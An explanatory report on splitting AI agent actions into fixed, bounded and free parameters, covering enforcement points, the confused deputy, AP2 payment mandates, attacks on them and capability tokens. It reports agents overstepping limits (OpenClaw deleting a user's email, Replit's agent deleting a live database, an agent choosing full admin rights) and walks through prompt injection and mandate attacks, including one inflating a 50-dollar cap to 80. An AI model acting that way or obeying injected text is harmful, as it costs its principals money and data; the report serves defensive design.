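# Letting AI agents choose some parameters of an action while people fix the others

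## How an action is divided between a person and an agent

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It places orders, sends messages, edits files and releases code. Every such action has parameters, which are blanks that someone must fill in before it can happen, such as the recipient and amount of a payment or the address and text of an email. Programmers call a parameter an "argument" when it belongs to a call to a software tool. The principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, can fill in some parameters, set limits on others and leave the rest to the agent.

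A person (the principal) might tell an agent to buy one camera for at most 50 dollars from one of two named shops before Friday. This purchase has at least six parameters. The principal can make each one fixed, by setting a single value; bounded, by allowing any value within a range or list; or free, by leaving the choice to the agent.

| Parameter | Fixed | Bounded | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Shop A | Shop A or Shop B | Any seller |
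| Amount | Exactly 45 dollars | At most 50 dollars | Whatever the seller charges |
| Item | One named model | Any model on a list of ten | Any camera the agent thinks suitable |
| Payment instrument | One debit card | The debit card or a gift card | Any card the agent can reach |
| Date | Wednesday | Before Friday | Any day |
| Number of repeats | Once | At most three times | As often as the agent likes |

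The camera instruction fixes only the number of purchases. It bounds the recipient, the amount and the date. In ordinary speech it also bounds the item, but a program can check for "a camera" only after someone has turned the word into a product category or a list of models. The instruction doesn't specify a payment instrument, and whether the agent may choose one depends on the software. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a protection system refuse access by default and grant it only where a rule permits, a principle they called fail-safe defaults. Software that follows this principle does not let the agent pay until the principal names a card. Otherwise, an agent working in a browser with three saved cards can use any of them.

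A constraint is a limit that a machine can check, such as "amount at most 50 dollars". For most rows of the table, the machine can check the constraint by looking only at the current order. Limiting the number of repeats requires more, because an agent could order the same 50-dollar camera five times, staying within the cap each time but spending 250 dollars in total. A stateful limit is a constraint like this one, which works only if something keeps count of earlier actions. AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a specification for signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to pay, has a constraint type for every row except the item.

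An email can be divided in the same way. A sales manager might fix the attachment (this month's price list), bound the recipients to existing customers and the sending time to office hours, and leave the wording free. The parameters of a software deployment include the code version, its destination, the release time and the number of servers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how GitHub's coding agent can upload its changes to a dedicated branch, a separate line of versions, but not directly to the main one. The agent is free to choose the code, but the destination is bounded. The destination of an upload can matter more than its content. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that the same upload is routine in a team's private repository but a leak in a public one.

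### Approving every action, or handing over the account

The agent could instead fill in all six parameters and ask the principal to approve each complete order. This takes attention, which people run short of. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests concern harmless commands, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each tester's coding session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

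The testers may have been more careless than usual because none of their own code was at risk. Still, the decline is consistent with Salerno and colleagues' survey on permissions, in which a third of the 107 practitioners said they had become less careful over time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a system that asks about more actions can be less safe than one that asks about fewer, if each routine request uses up attention that people will need for the dangerous one.

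Some requests don't give even an attentive reader enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks ordinary, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

Handing the agent the whole account takes no attention at all, which is presumably why people do it. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The price is the size of the worst case. If the camera limits hold, the principal can lose 50 dollars; an agent with the run of the bank account can lose the balance. In 80 of the 290 file reports the user had let actions through automatically. (Those reports count only trouble, so they cannot show how often unsupervised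 sessions go wrong.)

Dividing the parameters requires someone to write the limits before knowing what will come up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which are isolated workspaces with hard limits, as safe but laborious because each new capability needs configuring. People also don't necessarily write useful limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task (buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass, for instance). One group was asked to approve each action and blocked 60% of the overreach. A second was asked only about actions that an automatic reviewer had flagged, and blocked 54%. A third first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private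 data, and blocked 40%.

Yan's result is evidence against coarse advance rules, but it leaves open how well people would do with limits on amounts and recipients. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, but could not write a rule such as "up to 50 dollars, at these two shops". Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which sets no limit in advance, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

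Most products mix the approaches. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Of these, 16 let users set what the agent can access, 15 ask for approval as it works and 14 accept written rules. They rate approval as a strong guarantee, reasoning that every sensitive action needs explicit consent, but the 13.6% figure is hard to reconcile with that rating.

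### Why an instruction is weaker than a limit

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the conversation, and in Yue's account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, the compression dropped her instruction to wait. The agent started deleting emails, her messages telling it to stop had no effect, and she ran to the computer to halt it. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

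An instruction in words is part of the model's input. It works if the text is still there when the model produces the next action and the model gives it enough weight. An enforcement point is a component outside the model that compares the proposed action with the constraints and can refuse it. If Yue had given the agent a login that could read mail but not delete it, the agent could not have used that login to delete her mail, even after the sentence was lost.

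The check has to cover every route to the action, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. If an agent cannot delete messages through the mail tool but can log in to the same mailbox through a browser, it can still delete them. Many written rules have no mechanism to enforce them. Several popular coding agents read their rules from a plain text file, which Wang and colleagues judge "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

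Some enforcement points are language models. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a classifier that looks at each proposed command, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester experiment. That is far better than the humans did, but Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that it still missed 11%. Yan built a component that used a model to categorize software tools so that a user's rules could apply to them. Under a simulated "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have. Comparing 62 dollars with a cap of 50 doesn't produce such errors. Amounts, dates, counts and account numbers therefore suit hard limits, while "a camera" or "a polite email" requires a checker that can interpret language.

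### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Nobody was attacking Yue, but attackers can make instructions in words even weaker through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent will read to change what it does. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's text as one sequence, with no built-in boundary between them. In the camera example, a product description could contain a hidden instruction to pay a different account.

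Models have become much harder to fool this way. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, testing for Anthropic, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models working with the automatic reviewer. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's own reviewer on and 19.03% with full access. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that a reviewer could catch an attack disguised as routine work, such as a software package whose test instructions include downloading a second, malicious package.

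The principle of least privilege, an older idea set out by Saltzer and Schroeder, protects the principal even when the model is fooled. Every program runs with the smallest set of permissions its job requires, which limits the damage an accident or error can do. Saltzer and Schroeder considered limits on values as well as on whole files. Their examples of what a user might want include a file that opens only on weekdays between nine and four, and a salary file that shows only salaries under $15,000.

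Least privilege leaves a gap when a program acts for more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem and described a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed it, and the billing data was lost.

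In this report's terms, the file name was a free parameter. The user chose its value, and the compiler supplied the authority to act on it. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Hardy considered the obvious fixes, but barring the compiler from that directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive files would need updating for each new one. His solution was to have the user supply, instead of a name, an object that both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it. Today's capability tokens, which are credentials that include the holder's permissions, use the same idea.

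A shopping agent is in the same position as the compiler because it holds the buyer's authority to pay and also reads text from the seller. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because a designer can repair a compiler but cannot make a model reliably distinguish the buyer's instructions from the seller's text. David C therefore favors focusing on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do, and repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange that a model processing material from some party should have only that party's privileges. Taken strictly, the rule would prevent the camera purchase, since the agent must read the shop's page and the shop has no right to spend the buyer's money. Dividing the parameters is a looser version of the rule that lets the agent pay after reading the page, but only within limits that nothing on the page can change.

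### Breaches, wrong limits and bad choices

A breach occurs when the agent breaks a limit that the principal set, for example by paying 70 dollars for the camera or buying it from a third shop. Either nothing checked the action, as in Yue's inbox, or the check made a mistake, as Yan's sorting component did for 14% of forbidden tools. In both cases, the enforcement point needs to be fixed.

The agent can also obey limits that were set wrongly. The principal might type 500 instead of 50, or one of the two "shops" might be a marketplace where anyone can sell. Even a perfect enforcement point would let these purchases through. Wang and colleagues put the best-known agent accident of 2025 in this category. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, and they trace the loss to a configuration that gave it write access to live systems during development work. Loose limits are common. Anthropic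 found that among active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026, 5% had a rule allowing any command and another 43% had rules allowing any program in Python or a similar language to run, which is nearly as permissive. Agents can also set the wrong limits. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control, and the automatic reviewer stopped it.

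Finally, the agent can choose badly within the right limits. For example, it buys a 49-dollar camera that takes poor pictures when the other shop has a better one for 35. It is not always clear whether to blame the choice or the limit. In Yan's experiment, 15 overreaching actions ran automatically because participants had chosen "allow" for that category. One could fault the participants for a loose rule or the agent for doing something nobody had asked for. Designers face the same difficulty, and Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to separate what an agent may do from what its user meant it to do. A useful test is whether the principal could have stated a better limit beforehand. The principal could easily have done so for the live database. For the camera, a limit that ruled out every poor choice would have to name the model, leaving the agent only to place the order.

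## Signed payment mandates and the attacks tried on them

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a public set of rules for how AI agents pay for things. A buyer signs a mandate, which lists limits on a purchase, and leaves the agent to choose everything else. The companies that handle the payment check the agent's choices against the mandate.

Version 0.2 came out in April 2026 and added payments that an agent makes while the buyer is away. At the same time, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Version 0.2 seems to be the latest, because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described it in late August 2026, and *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a September paper on attacks against AP2, cites it as the specification.

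AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model involved, including the buyer's own agent, as a potential attacker and rely on the mandate's limits to contain the damage. According to the documentation, checking these limits keeps the worst-case financial impact "strictly bounded". That holds only if the mandate contains the right limits and someone other than the agent checks them.

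### Five roles and two kinds of mandate

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the product, fills the basket and places the order. The merchant is the shop, and the merchant payment processor takes the payment on its behalf. The credential provider, which could be a digital wallet, holds the buyer's cards and decides whether the agent may use one. The trusted surface is the screen where the buyer reads and approves a mandate, for example in a wallet app. One company can play several roles, so the agent's provider may also provide the trusted surface.

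In AP2, the shopping agent is expected to run on a language model, and the trusted surface must not. The other three roles may use language models to communicate but must do their checking in deterministic code.

Mandates come in two kinds because the merchant and the payment companies need different information. The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The Payment Mandate goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and any card network involved, and covers how the agent may pay. Each has an open form, which sets limits on a future transaction, and a closed form, which gives the exact details of one finished transaction.

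An open mandate can make a parameter fixed, bounded or free. If it contains a value for the parameter, such as one named payee, the closed mandate must repeat that value unchanged. If it contains a constraint, the closed mandate may have any value that satisfies the constraint. If it contains neither, the agent chooses the value.

A buyer who is present sees the finished basket and approves the closed mandates directly, much as in ordinary online shopping. Open mandates are for buyers who are away. If the buyer wants the 50-dollar camera but won't be there to approve the basket, the purchase goes as follows.

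1. The buyer describes the task, and the agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
2. The trusted surface displays both drafts. The buyer confirms their identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and approves, and the trusted surface has the mandates signed. Both contain the agent's public key, a number that lets anyone recognise signatures made with the agent's matching private key. A thief who copies the mandates can't use them without that private key.
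3. The buyer leaves. The agent picks a camera, and the merchant sends back a signed checkout with the item and the price.
4. The agent writes the two closed mandates and signs them with its private key. Each contains a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document changes the code, so a payment for one basket won't match another. A second hash ties each closed mandate to its open one.
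5. The credential provider checks the signatures and compares the closed Payment Mandate with the constraints in the open one. If everything agrees, it issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card that is meant to work only for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks that the hash matches the current basket and that the basket satisfies the open Checkout Mandate. It then passes the token to the payment processor.
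7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The processor and the merchant each return a signed receipt.

In the second step, either the buyer can sign the mandate with their own credential, or the company that provides the agent can sign it. If the company signs, the other parties rely on it to have shown the buyer the mandate first. AP2 requires the company to keep its signing key where the agent can't access it.

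A verifier must treat a constraint it doesn't recognise as failed, and it can send the purchase back for the buyer to approve in person. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The default could become more important as payment systems start to exchange mandates, because one system may not recognise a limit that another can express. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies are trying to connect their agent payment systems.

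The agent also decides how much of an open mandate each company sees, which protects the buyer's privacy. The agent could abuse this choice if hiding part of a limit loosened the limit. In AP2's lists of allowed merchants, the agent can hide individual entries but not the type of constraint, so hiding entries shortens the list. A list with no visible entries fails the check.

### What each constraint limits

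The Checkout Mandate has two types of constraint. One lists the allowed merchants. The other lists acceptable products by identification number, with quantities, so unlike the Payment Mandate, it limits which items the agent can buy. The basket has to match exactly. In AP2's example, the buyer wants one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with both the red and the blue shoes fails, and so does one with shoes but no socks. For the camera, someone, probably the agent, would first have to draw up such a list.

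The Payment Mandate has eight.

| Constraint | What it bounds | If the open mandate leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed payees | Recipient | The credential provider has no list to check the recipient against |
| Amount range | Amount and currency of one payment | One payment can be of any size, unless a budget applies |
| Budget | Total of all payments under the mandate | Repeated payments have no separate overall cap |
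| Agent recurrence | Number and spacing of payments | The agent should use the mandate once, but verifiers need not enforce this |
| Execution date | Earliest and latest date of payment | The agent can pay at any time until the mandate expires |
| Allowed payment instruments | Card or account | The agent can use any card or account the credential provider offers it |
| Allowed payment initiation service providers | The company that starts a payment on the buyer's behalf | Any such company can do it |
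| Reference | The open Checkout Mandate that the payment belongs to | Nothing ties the payment to the buyer's limits on items |

Several of these work properly only in combination. A cap of 50 dollars per payment, with monthly recurrence and at most 12 payments, limits the total to 600 dollars. But the maximum number of payments is optional, and if it is left out and the frequency is set to "on demand", which is permitted, the agent can make any number of 50-dollar payments. A budget of 600 dollars prevents this, but without an amount range the agent could spend all 600 on the first camera. Leaving out the execution date matters less if the mandate expires soon. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task, but doesn't require one.

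Both mandates can contain a list of shops, and a different party checks each list. The merchant checks the one in the Checkout Mandate, so a dishonest shop that isn't on the list could skip the check. The credential provider, which has less reason to cheat, checks the payee list in the Payment Mandate. Products have no such second check before the money moves, because only the merchant has to compare the basket with the buyer's list. The signed documents would still expose a false check in a later dispute.

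Even a payee list that everyone enforces may not identify the seller. *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of AP2 v0.2 (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), points out that a mandate can name a marketplace while a hidden seller behind it sets the terms, charges the fees and ships the goods.

### One mandate checked against another

In a worked example from the specification, an agent buys a pair of gold sneakers. The open AP2 Payment Mandate has three constraints. The amount must be between 0 and 20,000 US cents, the payee must be a shop called Demo Merchant, and the payment must belong to the buyer's open Checkout Mandate. The mandate expires after an hour. Thirteen seconds after the open mandate is created, the agent signs a closed mandate that pays Demo Merchant 19,900 cents with a card ending in 4242.

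The purchase would pass the credential provider's checks. Both documents use dollars, and the amount, 19,900 cents, is between the minimum of 0 and the maximum of 20,000. Demo Merchant is on the payee list, and the mandate is still within its one-hour limit. The hash in the closed Payment Mandate matches the one in the closed Checkout Mandate, so the payment is for the sneakers.

The purchase would fail if the price rose to 201 dollars. It would also fail if the shop charged 199 euros, because the currency has to match. The agent could choose a different card and the purchase would still succeed, because the open mandate contains no list of payment instruments.

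The agent might also order five pairs in five separate checkouts and sign a new closed mandate for each. Each payment would pass the checks above, because it would be for 199 dollars, go to the right shop within the hour and be tied to its own basket. The buyer would then have spent 995 dollars under a cap of 200. AP2 forbids this, but the prohibition is one of the weak parts of its text.

### Weak places in the specification

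Constraints are optional, except for the reference to the checkout, which AP2's security rules require. A verifier can check only the limits it finds, so it can't tell whether the buyer forgot to restrict the payee or meant to leave it open. A missing optional constraint is treated as permission, the opposite of how AP2 treats constraints that a verifier can't recognise. No later check corrects the omission, so the buyer has to notice it on the trusted surface, in a document that the agent drafted.

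Enforcing a budget or recurrence limit requires a record of earlier payments. For a budget, AP2 has the verifier add the requested amount to all earlier payments under the mandate, compare the sum with the maximum, and record the new total after approving. Since the credential provider must evaluate every constraint, this works well when one provider sees every payment. AP2 does not explain how two providers would share a total. If a mandate with a 1,000-dollar budget allowed two accounts at separate wallets, and each wallet counted only its own payments, the agent could spend 2,000 dollars.

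The definition of recurrence has a smaller ambiguity. A payment passes if the maximum is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences". A maximum of 12 allows 12 payments if the current occurrences include the payment under review, but 13 if they include only earlier ones.

AP2's rule against reuse applies to the shopping agent, which must not present an open mandate again until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Credential providers, networks and payment processors "may" reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. This is odd in a protocol that treats the agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent could ignore the rule, and the five pairs of sneakers would go through unless a verifier had chosen to check for duplicates.

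One remedy, from AP2's advice for implementers, is to put the agent's private key behind ordinary code that inspects each closed mandate before signing it, so that the language model can ask for a signature but not produce one. That code would be an enforcement point in the sense used in the previous section, though only the agent's provider would know whether it existed. On a plain reading, the buyer could also add a recurrence constraint with a maximum of one, which would oblige the verifiers to count uses of the mandate. A mandate without a recurrence constraint sounds stricter but imposes no such duty.

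The last weakness is a drafting error in AP2's example. Amount ranges are supposed to be whole numbers of cents, so 100 dollars is 10000, but the example gives a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which look like dollars. A developer who copied the example might write 50.00 for a 50-dollar cap. A strict verifier would reject the figure because it isn't a whole number, and one that read it as 50 cents would refuse the camera purchase. Either result is a nuisance, but the buyer loses no money.

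The reverse mistake is worse. If a correctly written mandate has a maximum of 5000, meaning 50 dollars, and a verifier built from the example reads it as 5000 dollars, the cap is a hundred times too high. The trusted surface wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would correctly show the buyer 50 dollars. The budget constraint is even less clear, since its definition states no unit and its example is 1000.00. Ordinary testing would probably catch such errors before real money moved, but a limit protects the buyer only if the party that writes it and the party that checks it interpret the number the same way.

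### Attacks on the first version

Two studies examined AP2 v0.1. One found problems in how the agent chooses a product, and the other in how the payment companies process the mandate afterwards.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping system that followed the procedure for buyers who are present. Its agents all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, and always searched for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten trials without an attack, an irrelevant product never came first. The researchers then hid an instruction in one product's description, as a dishonest seller might. That product came first in all ten trials, and in six of them it clearly contradicted what the buyer had asked for. All the mandates remained valid, because a signature proves only that nobody has altered a document since it was signed, regardless of why the agent chose the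 product.

In a second attack, a malicious user typed requests designed to obtain other customers' stored payment details. The system exposed another account's data in two of ten trials and tried to retrieve such data in three more.

These are small experiments on one fairly weak model, with invented data. Newer models probably resist better, as the Claude models in the previous section did, although those tests involved a coding agent's defences. The test of the first attack measured the product's rank, not purchases. A buyer who is present still sees the basket before paying and might notice the wrong shoes. Under version 0.2, buyers who use open mandates have a list of acceptable products instead of that final check. The list would block the injected shoes unless it was long enough to include them, in which case the attack would produce a bad choice within valid limits.

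Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied how signed mandates can be misused. In a replay attack, someone reuses a mandate, and in a context-binding failure, someone attaches it to a transaction it wasn't signed for. They tested a component that checks mandates at the moment of payment, switching off its defences one at a time. The system needed both to tie each mandate to its context and to let each mandate work only once, because these defences solved different problems.

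The extra checking added little overhead. The component had to store only as many mandates as were in use at the busiest moment, rather than every mandate it had ever handled, and cryptography accounted for most of the added time. This weakens any argument that AP2 had to leave duplicate checks optional because of their overhead. Budgets are a harder case because the running total must be kept for as long as the open mandate lasts.

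Version 0.2 adopts the first of these defences more fully than the second. Binding is now compulsory. The closed mandates for payment and checkout share a hash, each refers to its open mandate, and only the named agent can sign. In AP2's example, each closed mandate also names its intended recipient and contains a one-time number, which makes it harder to present the same closed mandate twice. But the protocol still relies on the agent not to write several closed mandates under one open mandate, unless the verifiers decide to do more.

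### The 48 threats in version 0.2

In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to version 0.2. They divided a transaction into five phases, from creating keys to storing records, and considered five ways companies might deploy the system. In the simplest, one shopping agent talks to one merchant agent. In others, several smaller agents share the work, a marketplace stands between buyer and seller, or both sides use the same software tools. The researchers then asked who could interfere at each point.

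Thirteen of the threats involve software or services that the system should not have trusted. In ten, the mandate comes to mean something the buyer didn't intend. Nine make a signature appear to come from someone with the authority to give it. Another nine, including mandate reuse, break the connection between what the buyer approved and what happens later. The remaining seven leave records that can't show who was responsible. To check their list, the researchers ran an automated tool that uses a different method of finding threats. It found 32 of the 48 and no new ones.

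Eight threats received a "high" severity rating in at least one type of deployment. The score is the average of two numbers between 0 and 10, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations and not known crimes. One number measures severity in the way security researchers usually do. The other adds up ten features of AI agents that could make an attack worse, such as autonomy, use of tools and unpredictability. Feeding an agent misleading material before it drafts a mandate scores 8.3 and 6.5:

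0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 = 7.2

A high rating starts at 7.0. Reusing a mandate scores 8.9 on the conventional measure, higher than misleading the agent. But with a single agent it scores only 4.0 for agent features, so its final score is 6.3. With several agents working in parallel, the final score rises to 6.7, which is still "medium". The list of eight therefore leaves out one of the clearest weaknesses in the specification, because the formula gives half the weight to how much AI contributes to a threat.

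One person assigned the original scores. Eight other experts from universities and industry then applied the same rules to a sample of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original. This makes it unlikely that the scores reflect one person's taste, but it can't show whether the rules measure the right thing, since everyone used the same ones. The scores also don't estimate how often an attack will happen or how much money a victim will lose.

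### Five demonstrations

The researchers had no complete public AP2 system to attack, and Google's code covered only part of the protocol, so they built a testbed with all five types of deployment. They demonstrated five attacks, which together covered the eight high-rated threats. One attack, described next, changes the buyer's limits on a purchase. The other four leave those limits alone and target the surrounding system.

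In one attack, a camera shop and its competitor sell through a platform where all parties share the same tools. The competitor collects details of live transactions and uses them to make the credential provider perform operations that should be off limits to merchants. This makes the credential provider a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The fix is to tie each tool to one server and require every caller to sign its requests with its identity and role.

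Another attack exploits a credential provider that stores many shops' payment tokens together without recording which shop each belongs to. A merchant can then obtain the token of a rival's customer. The provider can prevent this by labelling each token with its merchant and refusing requests for it from anyone else.

A third attack uses a look-alike address to make the shopping agent fall back to version 0.1, which lacks the newer protections against reuse. To prevent this, the agent should require an exact match and abandon the purchase otherwise.

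In the last of the four attacks, a thief with a stolen card runs their own shopping agent. A Payment Mandate can include data about the risk of fraud. According to the specification, the trusted surface collects this data, but in Google's reference code the shopping agent fills it in and nobody verifies it. The thief's agent reports a low risk and claims that an extra identity check has already been done, so the payment companies skip the check. They should accept risk data only if an approved source has signed it.

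A testbed can show that an attack is possible under stated conditions. Here, those conditions included the researchers' own decisions about how to build the parts that AP2 leaves open, and developers of a commercial system might decide differently. The researchers give no success rates for the five attacks and did not test what card networks and banks would do. A bank's fraud system might block some of these payments, or might approve them because the mandate is valid.

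The researchers also wrote a program that scans AP2 software for the threats on their list. It found 14 of 18 threats on their own testbed. One of the four it missed was misleading material in the version with several cooperating agents, the type of deployment in which the camera attack took place.

### How a 50-dollar request became an 80-dollar limit

In that attack, the user asks for one camera costing no more than 50 dollars and then leaves the agent to buy it. The shopping agent consists of several smaller agents, one of which compares each draft mandate with the user's request and raises an alarm if the amount is too high or a restriction is missing.

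An update to this checking agent's instructions then lets it accept differences that the circumstances seem to justify. The merchant may cause this update or just take advantage of it. Next, the merchant claims in its catalogue that a 50-dollar purchase may need authorization for up to 80 dollars, and that the recipient will become clear at checkout. Finally, the merchant's price tool returns a range of 50 to 80 dollars and no recipient. The agent's software therefore writes an amount range of 5,000 to 8,000 cents and no payee constraint. The checking agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no alarm.

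The trusted surface shows the user a camera with an expected price of 50 dollars, along with the 80-dollar ceiling and the open choice of payee, which it presents as flexibility for the checkout. The user approves. The merchant later charges 80 dollars for the same camera, and every signature and constraint check succeeds. The mandate also sets the user's original maximum of 50 dollars as the minimum price, so a shop that offered the camera for 45 dollars would have failed the check.

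This is an example of the wrong limit described in the previous section, since the agent never broke the mandate. The verifiers correctly enforced the 80-dollar limit. The records would not help the user much, because they show a valid approval of the higher ceiling. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) similarly complains that AP2's records don't help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve.

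The attack's success rate on real people is unknown, because the demonstration assumes that the user approves after seeing the 80-dollar figure. Some users would surely object. But most of Anthropic's testers let a plainly dangerous command through, and a higher ceiling with a plausible explanation looks far more innocent. The attack also works only if the merchant controls both the catalogue and the price tool and finds a checking agent with loosened instructions.

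Aviv and colleagues propose a repair for each of the three failures. The agent's provider should version and record changes to the checking agent's instructions, as with any other software release, and should move the rule about raising an alarm into ordinary code. The system should track the source of each piece of information, so that a merchant's text can supply a price but can never justify a higher ceiling or a missing restriction. The trusted surface should show the exact maximum, make clear when there is no payee restriction, and block signing if either differs from the user's request, unless the user explicitly permits it.

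The last repair would have stopped this attack even if the other two had failed, but only if the trusted surface had a record of the user's 50-dollar limit. In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandate that the trusted surface displays. If the agent is also the only source for the original limit, it can give that limit as 80 dollars, matching the mandate it drafted. To prevent this, the user would have to enter the 50 dollars directly on the trusted surface, in a box for the maximum price, before the agent had read anything from a shop.

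## Tokens that carry limits on what an agent may do

An AP2 mandate covers purchases, but agents also read files, book rooms and pass jobs to other agents. A capability token, which contains its holder's permissions and the limits on them, can cover any of these actions. A service can use the token to decide whether to allow a request, without looking up who is asking. The holder can also make a more restricted token for a helper, a step called attenuation.

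*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn about computers that run several programs at once, introduced the idea. In their design, each program has a list of capabilities, each of which identifies one object, such as a file, and the operations the program may perform on it. The operating system keeps the list, so the program can use it but not rewrite it. Companies that deal with each other over the internet have no shared operating system to protect such a list, so their tokens must resist tampering even while the party they restrict holds them.

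### Adding a limit without being able to remove one

Suppose an office manager has an agent pay for a party. The payment service gives the agent a token for payments of up to 500 dollars to a caterer, a florist or a printer. The agent wants a helper to deal with the printer and decides that 100 dollars is enough.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced a token that the agent can narrow by itself. Macaroons use HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key and the message can compute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The service starts with a secret root key, K, and each code then serves as the key for the next one:

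```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 71")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount at most 500")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "payee is caterer, florist or printer")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount at most 100")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "payee is printer")
```

The service computes the first three lines. It gives the agent the token's name, the text of the two limits and the code s2, but not K, s0 or s1. The agent can compute s3 and s4 from s2 without contacting the service. The agent then gives the helper the text of all four limits and s4. When the helper requests a payment, the service recomputes the whole chain from K and checks that it ends in s4 and that the payment satisfies every limit.

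To remove the last limit, the helper would need s3, which it never received and can't compute from s4. Changing 500 to 5,000 in the text would change s1 and every code after it, so the chain would no longer end in s4. The helper could add a fifth limit, "amount at most 1000", but this would have no effect because the payment must still satisfy the other four.

A macaroon can also require fresh proof from another company's service, for example that a certain user is still logged in. López-Alt (2013) studied the design formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*. According to Birgisson and colleagues, the proofs cover three versions of the design and show that messages to outside services need encryption that also detects tampering. The proofs concern only forgery, not limits that were set wrongly.

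Macaroons have two drawbacks for agents. Only the issuing service can check them, because checking requires K and anyone with K can forge tokens. They are also bearer credentials, so anyone with a copy can use them unless one of the limits ties them to a particular user or device. An agent might leave a copy in a log or in a message to another agent. Newer designs avoid both problems by using public and private keys, as AP2 does.

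### Limits on single arguments

Many online services use OAuth, a system that lets a program use a person's account on another service without learning the password. An ordinary OAuth permission is a short label, such as "payments", with no room for an amount. *Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), a 2023 OAuth standard, allows a structured description, such as a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant. Agents may not benefit from this yet. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 survey, found that the main protocols connecting agents to tools and to each other standardize only coarse permissions.

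RFC 9396 also provides no way for the holder of a token to narrow what it permits and pass it on. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes one. Each token lists the tools an agent may use and puts a constraint on each argument. An "exact" constraint fixes the argument, a range or a list of allowed values bounds it, and a "wildcard" leaves it free.

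If a token constrains any argument of a tool, it must list all of them. The enforcement point refuses a request that contains an unlisted argument or lacks a listed one. A developer who wants the agent to choose the payee freely therefore has to write a wildcard, whereas in AP2 leaving out the payee list, even by accident, gives the agent that freedom. However, a tool with no constraints at all accepts any arguments, so a developer who lists "pay" without constraints authorizes payments of any size to anyone.

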